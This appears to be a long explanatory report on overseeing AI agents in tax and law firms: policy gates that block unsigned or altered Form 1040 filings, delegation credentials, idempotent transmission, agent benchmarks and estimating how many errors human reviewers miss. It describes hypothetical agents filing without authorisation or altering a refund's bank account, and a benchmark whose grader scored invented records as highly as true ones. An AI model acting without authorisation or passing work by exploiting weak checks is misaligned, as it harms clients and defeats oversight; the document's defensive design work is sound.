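Clients use Form 8879 to authorise a firm to enter the PIN that signs their electronic return. The IRS's draft of the December 2026 version requires the firm to receive the signed form before it transmits the return or releases it for transmission. A client's spoken approval doesn't count, although practitioners may be tempted to accept it, according to The Tax Adviser.

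A firm could turn this into a policy for its gate:

```
WHEN the agent asks to transmit return R for client C:
    F = latest signed Form 8879 for C and this tax year,
        taken from the signing system
    IF there is no F, or the signing system does not answer:
        BLOCK
    IF hash(R) differs from the hash stored with F:
        BLOCK and ask C to sign this version
    OTHERWISE:
        ALLOW
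Log the decision before acting on it. If logging fails: BLOCK
```

The gate looks up the signature itself and doesn't rely on any field that the agent can edit.

The hash is necessary because the form includes so little of the return that two different returns can produce identical forms. The form's first part lists only five amounts: adjusted gross income, total tax, tax withheld, the refund and the amount owed. If the agent changed the bank account for the refund after the client signed, all five would stay the same, and a gate that checked only for a signed form would let the return through.

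This policy is stricter than the IRS's rule. Under IRS Publication 1345, which sets the requirements for e-filing individual returns, a client must sign again if a later change moves total income or adjusted gross income by more than $50, or total tax, tax withheld, the refund or the amount owed by more than $14. The table compares the two rules for a client who pays 22% tax on her last dollar of income.

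| Change after the client signs | New signature under the IRS's dollar limits? | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|---|
| Medical deduction corrected from $4,500 to $3,000 | Yes, because the tax rises by $330 | Blocked |
| Medical deduction reduced by $50 | No, because the tax rises by only $11 | Blocked |
| Refund redirected to another bank account | No, because no amount changes | Blocked |
| Software adds the time and internet address of the transmission | No | Allowed, if the hash leaves these fields out |

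The last row matters in practice because the IRS requires the internet address in every individual return, and a hash of the complete file would change when the software added that address. The signing system and the gate should instead compute the hash from the data the client reviewed, including her bank details.

Some firms will find asking for a new signature over $11 excessive. They could hold such a return instead of blocking it, and let the partner release it after comparing the two versions. They would still want a separate rule that always blocks a change of bank account.

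Form 8879 has no box for a hash of the return, so the signing system has to store one alongside the form. The IRS requires software to link an electronic signature to the document it belongs to and to lock that document after signing. This protects the signed form but doesn't tie it to one version of the return. The partner's approval also needs a hash to tie it to one version of the return.

### Credentials that limit the agent's authority

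The gate must also identify the agent requesting an action and whom it acts for, which a shared office account doesn't show. At the credit company Guda and colleagues describe, agents ran under service accounts with far more access than their tasks required. The company's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description, and reviewers found permissions that no role justified.

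In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), an agent carries proof of its authority. The design extends the technology that lets people log into one website with an account from another. It uses three digital credentials:

- The **user's credential** identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The **agent's credential** identifies the agent, and can describe what it is able to do.
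- The **delegation credential** refers to the other two and states what the agent may do. It should also say when the permission expires or how to find out whether the user has withdrawn it. The user signs it digitally.

The partner might sign a delegation credential that lets the filing agent transmit client 3316's Form 1040 for 2025 until midnight on 15 April. The gate would block the agent if it tried to file another client's return, or this one on 16 April. The IRS identifies the firm by its filing number and PIN, so the gate, not the IRS, would have to check the agent's credential.

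When one agent delegates to another, the second should not end up with more authority than the first. Credentials can enforce this limit cryptographically, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs. It would be especially useful where agents from different companies work on one filing.

The wording of the partner's permission also matters. Given the instruction "Don't share sensitive data," a language model may interpret "sensitive" differently from one case to the next. South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to use alone. They suggest having a model translate the instructions into exact rules about which files and services the agent may use, then having the user check the rules. They acknowledge that the user may miss a mistake in the translation.

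A credential that restricts what the software can do may not limit the firm's liability. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, a firm can be bound by an act it never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed that it had. South and colleagues think it is uncertain how this doctrine will apply to AI agents. If an agent sent an engagement letter without permission, the recipient would have no reason to ask for the agent's credentials.

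### Drafting, approving and filing as separate steps

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends pairing every tool that acts with one that only proposes. A tax firm could give its agent a tool called "propose filing", which places the finished return in a queue. Only the gate's software could transmit returns from the queue.

It is better for the partner to approve draft 7 before the client signs it, because the client may have to sign again if the partner later corrects a figure. The gate should run its checks at transmission, even if it already ran them when the return joined the queue, because someone may have edited the return in between.

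Publication 1345 gives firms three calendar days to submit a return once they have everything they need to file it. The three days probably haven't started for a return that still needs the client's signature, but they may have for one that is in the queue only because a partner is busy. The queue should therefore warn somebody before the third day.

### Filing once

Suppose the agent transmits the return and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The agent has no confirmation that the IRS received the return, so it may file twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up.

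The usual protection is to make the action *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The gate gives the filing a fixed label, such as "client 3316, Form 1040, 2025, original return", and records the label before transmitting anything. When a second request arrives with the same label, the gate looks up what happened to the first request.

| First attempt | Response to the second request |
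|---|---|
| The IRS accepted the return | Block it |
| The IRS rejected the return | Allow a corrected return, after checking Form 8879 again |
| No reply yet | Hold it and look for the IRS's acknowledgment |

A gate that blocked every repeat transmission would stop the firm from resubmitting rejected returns. The IRS treats a rejected return as not filed. A rejected return that the firm sent by the due date still counts as on time if the client corrects it and resubmits it electronically within five days after that date. If the firm can't fix the problem, it must take reasonable steps to tell the client within 24 hours.

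General limits on repeated calls do not reliably prevent duplicate filings. The rule in *One Policy, Four Interception Points* treats three identical calls within five minutes as a loop. It would stop an agent that is stuck repeating a search, but it would let a second identical filing through.

The IRS may catch some duplicates itself. Each electronic return has a 20-digit Submission ID, and the IRS's *MeF State and Trading Partners Reference Guide* (2021) mentions rejections for duplicate IDs. But if the IRS accepted the first copy and rejected the second, an agent that read only the latest reply would wrongly report that the return had failed, so the gate has to match each reply to its own attempt. Emails, invoices and payments often aren't checked for duplicates by the recipient, so for those the firm depends entirely on its own label.

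### What tests of gates have measured

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It describes an open-source gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis extracts all the text from a tool call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns associated with attacks, and then applies the user's policies. If it holds a call, the agent stops all work and waits up to five minutes for a reviewer to decide, but a partner at a tax firm would need much longer.

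| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 attacks chosen by the researchers | All blocked |
| 500 harmless calls | 6 false alarms (1.2%) |
| Delay over 1,000 calls on a local system | Median 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% under about 23 |

The delay is the most useful of these results for a tax firm. A language model commonly takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay from the gate. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds for a different gate, built by Uchibeke's employer. That is slower, but still negligible compared with the days a client may take to sign a form.

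The perfect score on attacks is much less informative. The researchers took the 48 attacks from published lists of known techniques, and built Aegis to recognise the same kinds of techniques. The test confirms that Aegis works as designed, but not how many attacks it would stop in a working office, where nobody has selected them. The sample is also small. Even if it had been a random sample of real attacks, a gate that missed 6% of them would still have caught all 48 about one time in twenty.

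None of the attacks in the Aegis test resembled an unauthorised tax filing. They included malicious database commands, attempts to read protected files and instructions hidden in text. Nian and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Aegis, list "unauthorized tool use" among the test's categories, but the Aegis paper has no such category. A text scan would find nothing suspicious in an unsigned return. To catch it, the gate must compare the return with a record in another system, which the Aegis test didn't cover.

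The number of false alarms would also depend on the agent's work. All six came from legitimate database searches that contained the word OR, such as a search for clients in one state or another. At the same rate, an agent that made 200 calls on a return would set off two or three false alarms per client. An agent that rarely searched databases might set off none.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing gate rules. Each rule has an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, the event is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The Form 8879 policy would fit the same pattern. The transfer is only an illustration, though, and the researchers tested the language on agents that write code, control a household robot and drive a car.

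The rules stopped more than 90% of the unsafe code and all of the robot's hazardous tasks, but they also reduced the share of safe tasks that the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules flagged 333 of the coding agent's programs, and the researchers let 58 of these run after inspecting them and finding them harmless. People had written the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so these results have the same weakness as the Aegis score.

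The team also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. In the driving test, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the human-written rules prevented them in all eight. Newer models may do better, but a firm should still have someone read every rule before the gate enforces it.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of a gate on tax filings or court documents. The closest evidence from 2026 comes from the credit company that Guda and colleagues describe. With the team's controls in place, agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, whereas staff had previously needed several days. This shows that a regulated business can run such controls without halting work, but it doesn't show how many wrong actions they prevented. The agents' outdated identity check points to another risk, since a gate would enforce an old policy as reliably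 as a current one.

### Sound procedure and sound law

A return that deducts the cost of a facelift could pass every check, because the gate can verify the signature, the hash, the partner's approval and the agent's credential, but not whether section 213 allows the deduction.

A firm can at least write rules that send doubtful cases to a person. For example, the gate could hold any return in which the agent classified a surgical bill as medical care and nobody has reviewed the classification. The rule trace already contains the information the gate needs. But the reviewer still has to notice that the bill describes a facelift, and every such rule gives her more returns to review. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them.

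## Measuring reliability over repeated attempts

How closely a partner needs to check an agent's returns depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how predictable those mistakes are. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent given the same client file twice can produce a correct return the first time and a wrong one the second. Vendors tend to quote a single average, such as "90% of returns correct", which doesn't show how often repeated attempts at the same file differ in this way.

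### Three agents with the same average

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting any tax return right, and its attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

Agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^5:

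| Agent | Average | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every return | 90% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on half the returns and has an 80% chance on the rest | 90% | 66% |
| Always succeeds on nine returns in ten and always fails on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

The second figure is the average of 100% and 0.8^5, which is about 33%.

A firm files most returns only once, so each of these agents would get about 90 of 100 clients' returns right. The third agent would still be the easiest to manage. If it always fails on returns with rental income, for example, the firm can find this out in a few tests and give those returns to a person. The first agent might fail on any return, including one it got right during testing.

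A similar-looking measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The first agent's pass@5 is 99.999%. Pass@k is useful in programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. An accountant with five different drafts of a return would still have to work out which was right, so a buyer should check which measure a vendor is quoting.

To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

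pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose an agent gets a return right in five of six runs. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and 5 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Simply calculating (5/6)^4 would give 48%. With so few runs, that shortcut tends to make an agent look more consistent than it is.

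### Long jobs and rare failures

Small error rates also add up within a single job. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly about 82% of the time (0.99^20). This assumes that errors are independent and nobody corrects them. In practice, the tax engine may warn about a missing figure and the agent may then fix it, but one misread bill can also cause errors in several later steps.

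Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without filing a return it shouldn't have. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

An agent that completes 100 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, 7,000 returns, the number Tax AI processed in one season, would include 210 bad filings. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 3,000 runs on one client's return would reveal little about other clients. To prevent unauthorised filings, a policy gate that checks for the signature is much more practical than trying to prove by testing that the agent will never file without one.

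### Tests of tax agents

*TaxCalcBench*, from July 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested whether four models could calculate Form 1040 for 51 synthetic federal returns when given all the necessary information. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 81% of the lines right but only 32% of the returns. Bock and colleagues ran every return four times at each setting and found that pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, fell steadily as k rose.

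Some failures came from errors of only a few dollars. The IRS requires people with taxable income below $100,000 to look up their tax in a table, but the models often calculated it from the tax brackets. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 calculated $2,789 instead of $2,792. When the researchers allowed errors of up to $5 per line, Gemini's score rose to 52%. A tax engine would have prevented these errors, but mistakes about who qualifies for a credit are harder to fix.

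Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, last updated on 4 September 2026, tests research instead of calculation. It has 193 private test questions, mostly on corporate tax, written by tax professionals. An agent has three hours to search the web, look up statutes and write an answer. A language model, GPT 5.4, then grades the answer against a list of required points, averaging about 24 per question. The points carry different weights, and the experts class about 40% of them as essential. An answer that misses an essential point scores zero.

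The score also depends on the citations:

task score = rubric score × (0.7 + 0.3 × citation quality)

The rubric score is the weighted share of points earned, and citation quality is the share of cited sources that are real, authoritative documents. If an answer earns 80% of the points but only half its citations are valid, it scores 0.8 × 0.85, or 68%. An answer with no valid citations keeps 70% of its rubric score, which is generous by the standards of a court or the IRS. The citation component also measures only whether a source exists, which is the easiest of the checks a lawyer would make.

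Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 77.6%, but only 49.2% of its 193 answers contained every required point. The share of answers that a tax department could use probably lies between these figures. Some of the incomplete answers may have omitted only a detail that a client would never miss.

The choice of essential points strongly affects scores, though. One public question asks whether New York and California refund a certain tax credit to a business partner when the credit exceeds the partner's own tax. Twelve of 18 models scored zero, eleven of them because they didn't explain how New York treats a partner with credits from several businesses. An answer could therefore score zero even if it was right about the refunds in both states.

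The two headline figures measure how complete the answers were, not how consistently the same agent would give a complete answer if asked the same question repeatedly.

### Tests of legal agents

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark is the closest equivalent for law firms. Harvey modelled it on how firms handle a client's matter. The agent receives a set of files and must produce documents such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a marked-up contract. It passes a task only if the work meets every criterion on the experts' list.

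*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. By 30 October, Gemini 4 Argon was passing 27.1% of 120 private tasks, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*. The test and its software changed between the two results, so better models may not explain all of the increase.

Gemini 4 Argon also met 96.3% of the individual criteria. The two results are compatible because each task has many criteria. If a task had 35, and an agent had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all only 27% of the time. A law firm could reasonably find such an agent useful for drafting, with about three in four drafts needing correction, but it would be a poor choice for sending documents to a court without human review.

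Rankings also differ between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more tax returns without an important error than any other model in TaxLab, but it passed only 9.2% of the legal tasks. A firm therefore can't choose an agent for legal work based on its tax results, or vice versa.

Grupen and his co-authors, who work at Harvey, also found that agents which checked a draft and then revised it passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. This is a large difference, since the best model passed only 7.1%. It is a correlation, though, so the agents that revised their drafts may simply have been better.

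The legal tasks ran without internet access, so they don't test whether an agent finds the right cases. They also don't include filing a document or writing to the other side, where a mistake is hardest to undo.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The best recent evidence on consistency comes from questions unrelated to law or tax. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, has 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

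The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a group of four questions as correct only if a model gave four correct answers to each question, or 16 in all. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be right.

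This is a substantial fall, but a smaller one than multiplying the average success rate would suggest. With independent errors at the same average rate, the top five would have got all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. They did better because their errors were concentrated in certain questions. The 59% in the example of five attempts is likewise the result if every task is equally risky.

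On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A tax firm could run its agent twice on the same file and compare the drafts. This would reveal many of the errors on questions the agent gets right only sometimes, but on questions it always gets wrong, an error would go unnoticed if the agent made the same mistake both times.

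About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. This could matter for an agent that reads scanned receipts, but the test used everyday scenes and simple charts as well as text. The models also worked without tools, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The exact scores therefore don't carry over to tax work.

Individual human testers also made mistakes. They answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that people found hard. A firm deciding whether an agent is reliable enough should measure its human preparers on the same returns.

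### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions with twelve measures, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The researchers tested 15 models on general research and customer service tasks. They ran each task five times under normal conditions, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

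| Dimension | What it would mean for a tax agent | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Two runs on one client's file give the same deduction. | Modest at best for every model |
| Robustness | The agent copes if the partner rephrases a request or a database stops responding. | Good when tools failed, uneven when instructions changed |
| Predictability | The agent is less confident about the returns it gets wrong. | Mixed |
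| Safety | The agent rarely breaks a rule, and does little harm when it does. | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

The researchers measured how consistent an agent's results were on each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is its success rate on that task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails, which makes the measure useful only alongside accuracy.

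Over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to do a task. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, so current models may do better.

Agents also tended to choose similar actions in each run but in a different order, so a difference in order between two runs' logs is weak evidence to an auditor that something went wrong.

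Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of their overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look excellent on average. A firm should similarly set a separate limit for unauthorised filings instead of averaging them with minor errors such as spelling mistakes.

### Stated confidence

An agent that could flag the returns it had probably got wrong would save a great deal of work. To be useful for this, its confidence needs two properties. *Calibration* means that when an agent reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. *Discrimination* means that it reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that is right on 90% of returns and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a partner can't use its confidence to choose which returns to check.

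Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved in the customer service tasks but not in the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. They tested five agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. None was clearly better than random guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. That last result is imprecise because there were so few failures to analyse, but it gives no support to a rule such as "review any return where the agent is less than 80% sure". A firm should check such a rule on returns whose correct answers it already knows before adopting it.

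### Errors in grading

Most of these scores depend on a language model that grades the answers, and strict measures magnify its mistakes. Suppose a perfect answer has to satisfy 24 checks, about the average in Tax Agent Bench, and the grader wrongly fails 1% of them. The answer would then miss full marks about 21% of the time. A lenient grader inflates scores by passing work that a partner would reject.

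Testers can compare the grader with human experts, but the raw agreement rate is misleading because it includes agreement by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 82% of the time. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reviewed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He selected the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

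*Humanity's First Exam* had a second model review the answers that its grader had marked wrong, and that model flagged about 3% of them as possibly right. The audit covered only these answers, so it couldn't reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted. The legal benchmark uses two graders from different companies and averages their results, which makes it less dependent on the quirks of one model.

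A grader may also check the wrong thing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which agents collect trade records. The scoring program checked the format of the records and the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the correct ones. A set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the true set. A test that checked only whether a tax return was complete and internally consistent would have the same flaw.

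### Faulty answer keys

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench* because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents appeared more accurate and better calibrated, since a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six physics benchmarks that its experts audited.

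An official answer in Vals AI's *TaxEval*, an older set of tax questions, also appears to be wrong. The published example describes a married couple with $300,000 of income in 2023 before investments, plus $20,000 of taxable interest and a $40,000 profit on a work of art. The official answer is that they owe $18,280 on their investments, which matches a 28% tax on the profit, 24% on the interest and a 3.8% surtax on both. But 28% is only the maximum rate for art and other collectibles. Even before deductions, the couple's $360,000 of income falls within the 24% bracket, so the profit seems to be taxed at 24% as well. That would make the total $16,680, which the test would mark as wrong.

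Vals AI stopped running TaxEval on new models in 2026 because scores had levelled off, with the best at 80.4%. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scored 74.5%, higher than some models released nearly two years later. The remaining questions may be too hard for all the models, but errors in the reference answers or the grading could also keep scores from rising.

Some flaws in benchmarks become visible only when agents get good enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues re-examined their 45 scientific tasks and found 15 with errors and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file that already contained it. Errors usually make agents look worse than they are, while shortcuts make them look better. The current version of the legal benchmark also dropped 17 criteria that no agent could have met.

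### Invented clients and changing software

Synthetic cases have known right answers and let testers share data without exposing anyone's finances, but they leave out much of the difficulty of real work. TaxCalcBench assumed that somebody had already collected every document and entered it correctly. In TaxLab, a simulated taxpayer answers the agent's questions, and simulated people can behave differently from real ones. Caban cites a study of customer service agents in which changing the simulated user changed success rates by up to nine percentage points.

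A firm can make the test more like its own work by using closed client files, if the confidentiality rules allow it. The filed returns are an imperfect answer key because the accountant may have made a mistake or chosen one of several acceptable treatments. Somebody has to examine the differences between the agent's answers and the filed returns before counting them as the agent's errors.

The firm should also test the complete product, because the software around a model can affect results as much as the model does. On the scientific tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 94.9% of the time in one agent program and 51.3% in another. A vendor that quotes a model's public score has therefore not shown how well its own product performs.

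Even a good test of the right product is out of date once the vendor changes the model, and customers may not control when that happens. Google's researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash, among other models, to select questions for *Humanity's First Exam*. By the time they ran the final test, Google had retired that model and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A tax firm whose agent relied on the older model would have been using one it had never tested. The models that grade tests change as well. In November 2025, Vals AI had to replace TaxEval's grader because the old model was no longer available.

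A firm should record the exact model, the agent's software version, the tax year and the grader with each test result. It can then repeat the test whenever one of them changes. With 50 test returns, it would probably notice a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60%, but it could easily miss a drop from 90% to 85%.

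## When human review catches errors

Professional rules rely heavily on a person checking an agent's work before it reaches a client, court or tax authority. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a firm needs to know how many errors they miss as well as how many the agent makes.

### Errors that get past review

Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 tax returns and makes an error in 100 of them. The firm doesn't have time to check every return, so it adopts an *oversight policy*, a rule for which of the agent's outputs or actions a person reviews. The policy sends 300 returns to review, including 70 of the 100 with errors. The reviewers catch the errors in 80% of those 70.

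- errors the reviewers catch = 0.80 × 70 = 56
- errors the reviewers miss = 70 − 56 = 14
- errors in returns that nobody reviews = 100 − 70 = 30
- errors left = 14 + 30 = 44

This is a fairly good policy. If the firm had picked 300 returns at random, they would have contained about 30 errors. The reviewers would have caught 24 of those, leaving 76 errors across all the returns. Under the actual policy, even perfect reviewers would miss the 30 errors in returns they weren't given.

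Reviewing all 1,000 returns would leave 20 errors if the reviewers still caught 80% of them. But the same staff would have less than a third as much time for each return. If their catch rate fell below 56%, the firm would file more wrong returns than it did when it reviewed 300.

### Estimating what the firm can't see

The result depends on how many returns the firm reviews (300), how many errors those returns contain (70) and what share of those errors the reviewers catch (80%). The firm usually knows only the first number. Its records show 300 reviews and 56 corrections, and would look the same whether the reviewers had caught all of 56 errors or half of 112.

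To estimate the catch rate, the firm can copy some finished returns, put a mistake in each and mix the copies into the reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. At an 80% catch rate, the reviewed returns would have contained about 70 real errors, of which the reviewers corrected 56.

The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. A misplaced decimal point is much easier to spot than a facelift deducted as a medical expense, so a test full of misplaced decimals would overstate how well reviewers catch the agent's errors. The firm must also ensure that no planted error reaches the IRS, for example by having its policy gate block the copies that contain them.

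To estimate how many errors the policy fails to send to review, the firm can check a random sample of the other 700 returns. Suppose reviewers check a quarter of them (175) and find 6 errors. If they catch 80% of errors, the sample probably contained about 7.5, so all 700 contain about 30.

That estimate is rough. Even if the 80% were exact, finding 6 errors would be consistent with anywhere from about 13 to 60 errors in the unreviewed returns. Checking the sample also increases the reviewers' workload by more than half. A firm could spread the sampling over a whole season and pool the results if the agent and the policy stay the same.

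Litigators already use sampling in e-discovery, the search for relevant documents among the parties' electronic files. Software sorts the documents, and people label a sample to estimate what share of the relevant ones the software found. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that courts have accepted this approach for more than a decade. Williams doubts that it can work for AI-generated documents, because each one is unique and checking it may take as much work as writing it. The objection is much stronger for briefs than for tax returns, because every Form 1040 has the same lines and an accountant can usually determine what belongs on each.

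Williams also points out that reviewers can't find omissions by reading the output. An invented case appears on the page, but nothing in a brief indicates that the agent missed a controlling decision. A return that leaves out a deduction can also look complete. The firm should therefore have an accountant redo some of the sampled returns from the client's papers instead of reading the agent's draft.

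### Choosing how much to review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for choosing an oversight policy and testing whether it works. They call it READY, short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. A firm would use it like this:

1. Define what counts as success for one kind of work, and run the agent on representative cases with known answers.
2. Split the cases at random into two sets.
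3. Use the first set to find the cheapest policy that meets a reliability target.
4. Freeze that policy.
5. Apply it to the second set. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

If the policy fails, the firm can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases, because that would fit the policy to the test.

The policies in the study use the agent's stated confidence. They accept an answer if the confidence is above a threshold and send it to a person otherwise. The reliability of the agent and reviewers together is

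R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that are right after the review. In the tax example, c is 0.7, a is 670/700 and h is 286/300, so R is 95.6%, which matches the 44 errors left in 1,000 returns. Here h is about 95% even though the reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, because most of the returns they see were right to begin with.

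Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI data company Scale AI, tried the method on 16 agents and 750 medical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent had to read a patient's records and decide whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used half the cases to choose each policy and the other half to test it.

On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases between agents with nearly the same accuracy. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so its policy sent fewer correct answers to review.

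No clinicians reviewed these cases. The researchers assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, then repeated the analysis with other percentages. The table shows how much review each agent needed.

| Reviewed cases assumed right after review | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

The gap between the agents almost disappears with perfect reviewers and nearly triples with weaker ones. The headline comparison therefore depends heavily on how reliably reviewers catch errors, which nobody measured.

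It's hard to judge whether 90% is realistic. If both halves of the cases were equally difficult, Sonnet 5 was right in a little under half of the cases its policy sent to review. To reach 90%, the reviewers would then have had to correct about four in five of its errors without making any right answers wrong. Cases that an agent is unsure about may also be hard for people, and Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' success could change with the policy.

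The policy for Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewer success as low as 67.7%, and the policy for GPT-5.4 with reviewer success as low as 80.5%. A firm could measure its own reviewers' success on test cases and reject a policy if they fall short of its minimum.

On the second half of the cases, GLM-5.2's policy sent only 10.9% to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It failed because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5%, was below the target. To allow for this, the researchers had aimed five percentage points above the target when choosing policies. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with this margin and only 46% without it. A firm that picks a threshold that only just reaches the target on last year's returns will probably miss the target this year.

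Some agents' confidence scores were of little use in deciding which cases a person should review. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values across all its answers, and the only policy that qualified sent every case to a person.

The share of cases needing review also depends on what counts as success. In about 22% of runs, the agent made a serious procedural mistake, sometimes while reaching the right answer. When the researchers counted these runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53% to 70%. A tax firm would similarly have to decide whether a correct deduction counts as a failure if the agent supported it with the wrong document.

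The method would suit tax returns, but the medical figures are little guide to how much review a tax agent needs. A target of 76% would be far too low for filed returns. To show 99% reliability with the same confidence, a firm would need about 300 test returns, all error-free.

### How well people check AI's work

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed realistic legal assignments. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that searches legal sources. Both tools improved overall quality on four of the six assignments, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed.

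The students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent AI, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). Students working without AI produced about as many as those using Vincent AI. These totals count only the errors that remained after the students had finished, like the 44 in the tax example. We can't calculate a catch rate from them without also knowing how many false statements the tools produced.

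The numbers are also small. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about one time in 17. Newer models have replaced the ones in the trial. Practising lawyers may also check more carefully than students, or have less time to check.

Evidence from practising lawyers comes mostly from interviews and court cases. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders said misleading summaries and wrong interpretations were harder to detect than false citations. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), many of the first lawyers to face sanctions over AI errors said they hadn't known AI could invent cases, or had treated it like a legal database. They had an obvious motive to say so, but some may well have trusted the software too much.

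People may check AI output more carefully after finding fabricated citations in it. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for how much they verified AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more citations will also find more fabricated ones, so the survey can't establish whether the checking or the bad experiences came first.

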